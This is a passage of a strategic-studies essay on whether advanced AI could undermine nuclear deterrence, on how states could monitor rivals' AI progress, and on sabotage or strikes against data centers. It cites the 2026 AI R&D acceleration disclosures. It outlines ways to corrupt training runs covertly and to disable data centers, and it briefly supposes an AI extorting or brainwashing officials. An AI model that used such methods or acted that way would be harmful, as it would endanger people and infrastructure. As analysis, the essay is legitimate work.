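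Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that thought nuclear war unavoidable might therefore attempt a disarming strike at odds of success it would never accept in peacetime.

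### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker that could not find every nuclear weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching the rest. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. Malware designed to block the order would have to enter isolated, closely monitored networks, stay hidden, and then work the first time on every critical channel. The attacker could not test it on the real network because the victim might mistake a test for the start of an attack.

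Even a successful attack on the victim's communications would have only a temporary effect. Fearon notes that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored its communications. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if its leadership was destroyed.

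Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are not networked and can run on 1950s technology. They think hackers might do better against the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy, too, considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess, because outsiders cannot know what flaws secret networks have or whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

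A defender can disconnect more equipment from outside networks and give its crews printed tables of random codes, but disconnecting computers does not protect the people who operate them. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or extort officers in the chain of command, or even a country's leaders, and admits he does not know what could be done about it. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

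### Near-perfect missile defense

A missile defense has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit objects traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States could probably stop a single missile but not a barrage. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help predict trajectories, recognize decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the defender would need reliable data on enemy decoys to train the recognition software, and the enemy could falsify that data during its missile tests.

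Missile defense becomes more threatening when it follows a first strike, because it then has to stop only the surviving missiles. In the earlier example, the 100 launchers carry one warhead each and no decoys. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of intercepting each warhead that gets away, a given warhead has only a 0.5 percent chance of reaching its target. The chance that none arrives rises from 0.6 percent without the defense to about 61 percent with it, which still leaves a 39 percent chance of losing at least one city.

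Pimpale expects AI to make the necessary hardware affordable by the mid-2030s. At present, if a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. He argues that automating intellectual labor could cut military costs tenfold, and he imagines an interceptor for $100,000. But that price would require a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

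His evidence also doesn't support a tenfold cost reduction. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration takes 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, between 31 and 51 percent of the cost would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Larger savings would have to come from production, where Pimpale points out that AI could replace some engineering work and make expensive components cheaper. The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, already has an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI.

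Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. The target country could release underwater drones near ports, or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country before a war. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never managed to stop. An attacker would need near-total surveillance of its own borders and coasts as well as a missile shield.

### Weapons not yet imagined

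Hendrycks and colleagues also include "unknown unknowns" among the weapons that could end mutual vulnerability. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. An analyst in 1930 who listed every known threat to a city would have missed the atomic bomb. Similarly, advanced AI might find a new way to disarm a nuclear power, even if the routes known today look difficult.

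Fearon objects that strategy becomes impossible to discuss if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Threats would be endless and defense impossible, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. Racing to build such a system would also make little sense, since no one could trust even their own government with it. He proposes starting with what an AI could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in private.

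He acknowledges that these limits are loose, but the coin toss matters for deterrence. If a launcher crew picks its next hiding place at random, even a superintelligence has no pattern to learn, so the attacker still has to observe the launcher. Production delays would also limit new weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Goldstein and Salib discuss, imagines billions of tiny drones disabling an enemy's nuclear forces, but someone would have to build them and get them into place unnoticed.

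### Whether the defender has time to respond

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence. They warn against both underrating AI and assuming that a godlike system could do anything. Fearon thinks it very unlikely that AGI would give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared forces. He accepts that it could make a strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the resulting arms race would be dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the threatened state could adapt in time.

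Winter-Levy frames this as a question of whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, rivals are vulnerable for a time. Projects such as a missile shield or a vast network of ocean sensors would take years and be visible from outside, so rivals would have time to respond. But AI could quickly improve the analysis of data that an intelligence agency already collects, and rivals might never find out.

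The record favors the defender, at least when change is gradual. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. But China, the weakest of the three big nuclear powers, has since become harder to disarm. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads, about a third of today's figure.

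A breakthrough in locating nuclear weapons during an intelligence explosion would be a harder test of whether a nuclear arsenal could survive. China would be the most likely victim if the breakthrough came in peacetime, while most of its warheads were still in storage. The attacker's leaders would also have to trust the intelligence. Lalwani asks whether a US president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty would believe it, and whether he would then risk American cities on it.

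### Dominating a rival without disarming it

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lesser superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. It could come from advanced drones or from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. This is easier to imagine than a disarming strike, because the leading country doesn't have to find every hidden nuclear weapon.

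North Korea shows that a surviving deterrent can protect a much weaker state. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have been unable to make it give up its weapons. To explain this, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually does when its own survival is at stake.

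This protection does not cover everything a state values. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more proxy wars, because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war over distant conflicts. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also thinks that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

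Losing influence abroad would not normally justify a preventive strike on a nuclear power, but it is harder to say whether the infrastructure weapon would. A government whose power grid and hospitals had stopped working would still have its missiles, and might regard the attack as a threat to its survival.

### When fear is enough

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. American missile defenses could not have stopped Russia's arsenal, but Russia's fear of losing its deterrent to them seems to have contributed to its decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean.

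Some responses to this fear are fairly safe, such as building decoys or disconnecting command computers from outside networks, but others make war more likely. A government might disperse its launchers, which a rival could mistake for preparation to attack, or plan to fire on the first warning of incoming missiles, which leaves little time to discover a false alarm. It might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling it. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

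A state that fears being disarmed could also attack its rival's AI program. Pimpale lists sabotaging training runs and striking data centers among the defender's options, but argues that these would work only before the rival had trained the systems that threatened the defender's nuclear forces. That gives the defender a reason to act while its evidence is still weak. The rival would struggle to reassure the defender, because proving that its analysts have no software for finding submarines is harder than opening a missile field to inspectors.

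## Could a rival tell when to act?

A state that plans to stop a rival's AI breakthrough by force needs convincing evidence before it attacks, but if it waits too long, the breakthrough will already have happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives hypothetical examples of two mistakes the state could make. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. This mistake could start an unnecessary war. In a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

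Arnold criticizes MAIM because he thinks it requires the United States and China to observe each other's AI work better than they can. But any government considering a strike faces the same problem.

### What outsiders can see

| What outsiders can watch | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and heat | The size of a data center and when it is running | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
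| Construction | Computing capacity, often many months ahead | Who will use it, and for what |
| Chip purchases | The total computing power a country could assemble | How efficiently its developers use it |
| Published research | Methods that developers are willing to share | Methods that they keep secret |
| Released models | The least that a developer can do | Whether it has stronger models in-house |

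Most of these signs show what goes into AI development. Arnold argues that better algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and none of these is visible in satellite photographs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took much less money and infrastructure to develop than leading American models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and an analyst who had counted only DeepSeek's chips would probably have been surprised too.

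Physical signs may also become harder to read. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that developers might spread training across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the heat from today's largest data centers makes them hard to move underground.

Released models give a more direct measure of progress, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also looked at AI companies'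 revenue and the price of computing power, which might rise if algorithms improved faster than the supply of chips grew. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

A potential attacker most needs to know how much of the AI research is being done by AI, since that would drive an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

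### What spies could add

China can probably track American AI progress more easily than the United States can track China's. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models and describes their security as shockingly lax. Chinese labs would be harder for American spies to penetrate, because the leading firms have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. The Americans' one advantage is that Chinese firms increasingly publish models that anyone can download and examine. This asymmetry is worrying because, according to RAND's analysis, the first state to reach AGI may be more likely to attack than its rival. If the United States got there first, it would be deciding whether to attack while knowing less about Chinese progress than China knew about American progress.

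Spying also makes the evidence worse. A spy who can read a lab's results to check its progress can usually steal its methods too, so the lab has good reason to keep all spies out. Arnold adds that a state close to success might spread false information to look further behind and avoid sabotage.

Even a spy with excellent access might struggle to interpret what they found. The closest public test of this comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the company's permission. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and they interviewed employees. A spy would have seen less and could not have asked for explanations. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later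 redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

A government would then have to predict how the technology would change the balance of power. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers this far harder than tracking a rival's current work. China might have an accurate picture of an American project and still misjudge its consequences.

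### Where to draw a red line

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, set out seven conditions for successful deterrence in April 2025:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
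6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

The conditions about ability, will and cost belong to the wider argument over whether threats of sabotage would work. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it has no red line that meets the first three conditions. He contrasts it with American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but a large-scale attack on the island would be hard to mistake for anything else.

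Dan Hendrycks has proposed a red line for AI, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Abecassis objects that this line comes too late. The proposal allows AI that writes software by itself, but that is only a short step from AI that does all the research. A rival would have to notice that step and respond before it led to a decisive advantage.

Another difficulty is that capability rises by degrees. A developer might let AI write code this spring, choose experiments in the autumn and design most of the next model a year later. None of these changes looks like a reason for war, and a rival that objected to one would have to explain why it had accepted the one before. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance "salami slicing". Anthropic has already passed one part of Hendrycks's line, the "thousands of AIs", in this way. It had about 30,000 AI agents doing research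 and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Whether a rival thinks the whole line has been crossed now depends on how it interprets "fully automated".

Moving the line back to the abilities that would make automated research possible doesn't help much, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can add to its abilities after training. Inspectors might be able to tell whether a rival had crossed the line, but Abecassis considers the argument for how a state would secure inspections circular, because the state is supposed to win them by threatening sabotage, yet without them it can't tell when its rival has done something that warrants the threat.

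He would prefer a much earlier line, such as limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a country concentrates in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these fairly well. But such a line would hold back all advanced AI, along with some of its benefits, and both countries are already building on an enormous scale. A state that drew the line today would probably be threatening war over projects its rival had already started.

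Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the similar example of Russian jets near NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so.

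Ambiguity can deter, but in both examples everyone can see what the rival has done, since a blackout is obvious and radar can track a jet. With AI, the rival doesn't know how much progress would provoke a response, and the state making the threat doesn't know how much progress the rival has made. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks and greater transparency to reduce this uncertainty, which would help if both governments agreed.

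Another reply is that graduated responses can reveal China's red line. IAPS expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, not missiles, which would show Washington that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate. This works only if Washington notices the sabotage and knows who did it. Abecassis points out that developers might not immediately notice damage to a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who is responsible. That may be true, but Washington can't learn where China's red line is from a failed training run with no known cause.

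The two camps also disagree about how much time a state would have to act. Arnold cites Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years from the start of fully automated research. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of their proposal, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a mistaken strike.

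### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is months from a decisive breakthrough. It watches a set of indicators that sound an alarm in 80 percent of cases where a breakthrough really is near and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the chance that an alarm is right is

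(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135,

or about 30 percent.

In 1,000 such situations, a breakthrough is near in 50, and the alarm sounds in 40 of those 50. No breakthrough is near in the other 950, but the alarm still sounds in 95 of them. The service therefore gets 135 alarms, of which only 40 are right, even though the indicators are fairly good.

| Indicators | Chance that an alarm is right | Share of real breakthroughs missed |
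|---|---|---|
| 80% of true cases, 10% of false ones | 30% | 20% |
| 100% of true cases, 10% of false ones | 34% | 0% |
| 80% of true cases, 5% of false ones | 46% | 20% |
| 80% of true cases, 1% of false ones | 81% | 20% |
| Two independent sets of the original indicators, both of which must sound | 77% | 36% |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the odds that an alarm is right, because the situations that can produce a false alarm outnumber real breakthroughs by 19 to one. Catching every real breakthrough hardly improves those odds. A second source also helps a lot, but only if it is independent. If a satellite image of a new data center and an intercepted order for chips both come from the same cloud computing project, the order adds very little to the image.

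The starting estimate matters as much as the indicators. If the service had started at 20 percent, the same alarm would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent if it had started at 1 percent. Two governments could see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because one already believed that superintelligence was close.

In the earlier model of war over a shift in power, a strike that would delay the shift by just two periods is worthwhile only if the shift is more likely than not, even with no risk of nuclear war. An alarm that is right 30 percent of the time falls well short of that threshold. One that is right 81 percent of the time would justify a strike only if the chance of a nuclear exchange were below about 3 percent, assuming the harm from an exchange equaled the value of the whole prize.

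Frightened leaders may reason differently. Arnold worries that a government might believe that failing to notice a rival's breakthrough would end its independence, but that it could survive the consequences of attacking by mistake. If each side thought the other reasoned this way, each would also have a motive to strike first.

The more often a rival checks for signs of a breakthrough, the more likely it is to get at least one false alarm. Suppose its intelligence service checks its indicators every three months for three years while no breakthrough is near. If each check has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 12 checks is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

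### What the 2026 disclosures reveal

In September 2026 two American companies published evidence about how much AI research their own systems were doing. Anthropic said its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Beijing could learn this without spying, because the Chinese technology news site IT之家 published the figures and details of the method by the next morning in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

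Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None was at AL5.

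A foreign analyst could reasonably infer that automation at Anthropic was rising fast, but would have trouble predicting when it would be complete. The share will reach 100 percent in early 2028 if it keeps growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, or before the end of 2026 if it keeps multiplying as it did between February and August. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is right. Even at 100 percent, people would still be supervising.

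The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If the AI-led work once took 26 percent of staff time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only about 35 percent faster. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if experiments have to wait for scarce chips.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help is some way from Hendrycks's red line, though OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

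METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, came closer to measuring speed. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that progress before the speedup may have been unusually slow.

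METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. A foreign intelligence service that relied on power use and chip purchases would therefore probably have missed it.

Released models would have given a better but still incomplete picture. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen steady progress except for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, the hidden models did not change the picture completely, since an estimate that Anthropic published without the newest ones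 had put the speedup at 1.7, well within METR's range of uncertainty.

Stolen documents could have misled a rival more than public ones. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A spy who obtained only these polls might have wrongly reported an intelligence explosion. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

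Activity figures can mislead in the same way. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster. Foreign governments therefore know that Anthropic is speeding up but not how, so they can't judge for themselves whether it will continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that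 conclusion.

An analyst who started with a 5 percent estimate that a company was months from a decisive breakthrough should probably not raise it much on this evidence. Such a company might well publish figures like these, but so might one that was years away, especially if, like Anthropic, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the analyst thinks the disclosures are twice as likely from a company months away as from one years away, the estimate rises from 5 percent to just under 10. At that level, a strike would not be worthwhile in the earlier model even if it settled the contest permanently and carried no risk of nuclear war.

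## What could an attacker do, and would it work?

A government that decided to stop a rival's AI project would have several options, which Hendrycks and colleagues rank by severity on an "escalation ladder". Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, and kinetic (physical) attacks on data centers or power plants. At the top are broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens or hits targets unconnected with AI. They think sabotage is easy enough to make bombing unnecessary in most cases.

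| Rung | Would the victim notice, and know who did it? | Likely delay to the project | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often not for months or years | None, and the spy's own side may speed up | Better security |
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps not at first, and the culprit may stay unknown | Weeks to months per success | Finding the fault and restarting from a clean copy |
| Overt cyberattack | At once, though proof of who did it may take longer | Hours to months | Restoring power and cooling, or replacing broken equipment |
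| Kinetic attack | At once, and missiles usually reveal their sender | Months to a year or more | New buildings, power equipment and chips |
| Broader hostilities | At once | Unpredictable | An end to the war |

No state is publicly known to have done more than spy on a rival's AI project, so these estimates of delay are rough judgments based on ordinary outages, construction times and attacks on other industries.

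Espionage doesn't slow the victim down, but the attacker needs it for every more aggressive option, to learn which sites matter and when to act. It can go unnoticed for a long time. According to American prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers in May 2022, and Google did not find out until December 2023.

Covert sabotage would make training fail, or produce a weaker model, without the developer noticing the interference. A saboteur could hope to hide it among ordinary faults, which are common. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. But Meta's engineers kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the latest copy. Sabotage that only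 stops a run therefore achieves little. Secretly corrupting the model sets the developer back further, because it has to work out when the damage began and discard the work done since. If it discovers in week ten that the corruption began in week four, it loses six weeks' work plus the time spent investigating.

The attacker may also have prepared its access years earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could contain Chinese components planted for surveillance or sabotage. Moving production of those components to the United States would take years.

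An overt cyberattack could shut off a data center's electricity or cooling. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the utilities restored it within about six hours, partly by sending crews to operate equipment by hand. Breaking machinery would do longer-lasting harm, since utilities often wait two years or more for a new large transformer.

The victim might also struggle to decide whom to blame. In seven games RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, players acted as American officials facing a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Predd and colleagues report that the mixture of protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and violence confused the players, who found it hard to identify the attacker and choose a response quickly enough for either to be useful. An attack on a single data center in peacetime might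 be easier to trace, but a government would still want strong proof before retaliating against a nuclear power.

Kinetic attacks would probably cause the longest delays of any measure aimed directly at a data center, though the length would depend on the victim's supply of chips and power. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Memphis data center, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. A government that had spare chips and could override planning rules might replace a lost site almost as fast, but one that had to order chips and transformers could wait far longer.

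In broader hostilities, the attacker tries to make the victim give up by hurting something else it values. Such hostilities could delay AI more than any attack on data centers would. A blockade of Taiwan, for instance, would cut American developers off from their main source of advanced chips, but a state that went this far would have chosen a general war.

### How much time destruction buys

Destroying half of a country's computing power does not double the time it needs to finish an AI project. Suppose progress is proportional to the computing power in use, and an attack destroys a share f of what the project uses. The victim replaces all of it after T months. If the project would have run for at least that long anyway, the delay is

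f × T.

An attack that destroys 60 percent of the project's computing power for 12 months therefore delays it by 7.2 months.

The victim could shorten the delay by taking chips from other uses. Say a country has 100 units of AI computing power, of which 50 serve the project and 50 serve customers. An attack destroys 60 units, spread evenly, and leaves 20 for the project and 20 for customers. If the government moves all 40 to the project, the project runs at 80 percent of its former speed and loses only 2.4 months of work over 12 months.

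| Attack | Government leaves customers' chips alone | Government takes over customers' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 60 of 100 units, spread evenly | 7.2 months | 2.4 months |
| Destroys only the project's 50 units | 12 months | The time it takes to move |

In the last case, the attacker destroys the right site, yet the project continues at full speed elsewhere. Moving the project would be harder in practice, because some of the customers' chips would be older or too scattered to train a large model, and people would lose services they depend on. But a government that thought its survival was at stake might accept both problems. An attacker therefore cannot rely on destroying one site. It has to destroy a large part of the country's advanced computing power, or strike so close to the project's completion that even a short interruption matters.

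The calculation also leaves out any delay to the attacker's own program. If the victim retaliates in kind and delays that program by the same amount, the gap between the two programs is unchanged.

### Hundreds of targets

China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, according to a report described on a George Washington University news site. In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued against MAIM partly on the grounds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

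This argument is strong against a plan to destroy all of a country's AI, but weaker against a plan to stop the largest training runs, because many of the 250 sites are small or only announced and frontier computing is much more concentrated. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that American data centers were reaching a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. An attacker might need to hit only a few dozen such sites. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, gives a similar scale in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, saying that the resources for AGI exist in dozens of facilities around the world and that the number is growing every day.

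The smaller Chinese sites still matter as reserves. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80 percent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Much of it was poorly suited to training large models, but it would be more useful after an attack.

The United States has long-range bombers and cruise missiles that could reach targets in China with conventional weapons. Its June 2025 attack on three Iranian nuclear sites involved more than 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers, even though Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defense. China's air defenses are far stronger. Data centers are easier to destroy than Iran's bunkers, so a few missiles might disable each one, but at four missiles per site, even 250 ordinary buildings would take 1,000 missiles. The United States would be using them at the start of a war with China, when it would also need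 them against ships and airfields.

China has fewer ways to attack the continental United States without nuclear weapons. Its bombers lack the range, and the conventional missiles it has built in large numbers can reach bases such as Guam but not the continental United States. A submarine carrying cruise missiles would have to cross the Pacific undetected. In 2023 the Pentagon said China might be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. These would have the range, but American commanders who saw one approaching could not be sure that its warhead was conventional.

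China might not need missiles, though. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, with 117 small drones smuggled in by truck. The operation took about 18 months to prepare. Chinese agents with drones could presumably reach an American data center too. Defense.info notes that the Pentagon has yet to fully extend the planning for its Golden Dome missile shield to such sites. Even if it did, a missile shield would do little against a drone launched from a nearby road.

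Some American computing power is also closer to China. The Modern War Institute expects new clusters of data centers to change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. China's existing missiles could reach many sites in that region, so moving computing power there may expose it to attacks that China cannot carry out against data centers in Virginia or Texas.

Geography favors the United States, but in the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize, China has to stop an American project. China would have to rely mostly on hackers, insiders and agents, and it could not predict with much confidence whether they would succeed.

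### Scattering, burying and copying

Developers already spread some training across several sites, mainly because one place can't supply enough electricity. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers in 2023. Researchers at Epoch AI have sketched a ten-gigawatt training run spread over about two dozen sites, linked by thousands of kilometers of fiber, and judged it technically feasible. If the sites were equal in size and the developer had prepared to continue after losing one, destroying a site would reduce the project's computing power by about 4 percent. The attacker could also cut the cables between sites, which is easier than destroying a building, but cables are much quicker to repair.

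Burying a data center would protect it from small drones and ordinary bombs. Iran installed about 2,700 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, under a mountain at Fordow, and the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on the site in 2025. But centrifuges use very little electricity. A large data center uses far more and has to release it as heat, so its power lines and cooling equipment would still be exposed on the surface even if the chips were safe.

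Cost alone might not rule out burying data centers. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of which goes to Nvidia. At the midpoint of $55 billion, everything else costs about $20 billion. If building underground doubled those other costs, the total would rise to about $75 billion, an increase of 36 percent. Time would probably be a greater obstacle, because a developer that took the time to build underground could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

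Finished AI models would survive even the complete destruction of the data center where they were trained. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which store what the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight needs one byte, so it fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A developer can keep copies in several cities, and a spy who has stolen a copy can still use it after the data center is gone. When a company publishes its weights, as many Chinese companies do, no attack can destroy every copy.

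Bombing data centers after a model has been trained can still limit its use, because the model needs chips to run. A government that wanted to use 10,000 copies as researchers would depend on large data centers, and losing them would limit how many it could run at once. But the attack would come too late to prevent the breakthrough. The attacker could only try to keep the victim from exploiting it, and the victim would already know how to build the system again.

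### What happened in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in March 2026 are the best evidence of how well modern data centers withstand attack. Amazon said drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power. Water used to put out fires caused further damage.

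Amazon divides its data centers in each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at about the same time. Amazon first said that recovery would take at least a day, then warned that it would be prolonged and urged customers to move their work to other regions. How long a customer was offline therefore depended largely on whether it could switch to an up-to-date copy elsewhere or had to wait for repairs.

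The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable large commercial data centers, and that spreading a service across several buildings offers little protection when an enemy can hit them all. They are weaker evidence that bombing would stop an AI project. These facilities mainly ran services for banks, shops and governments, which suffer as soon as a connection fails. But a training run can stop for a week, resume from its last saved copy and lose only that week. Amazon's sites on other continents also kept working. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, so it could count disruption alone as success.

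TechRadar claims that the attacks also knocked American military capabilities offline, but it gives no source.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

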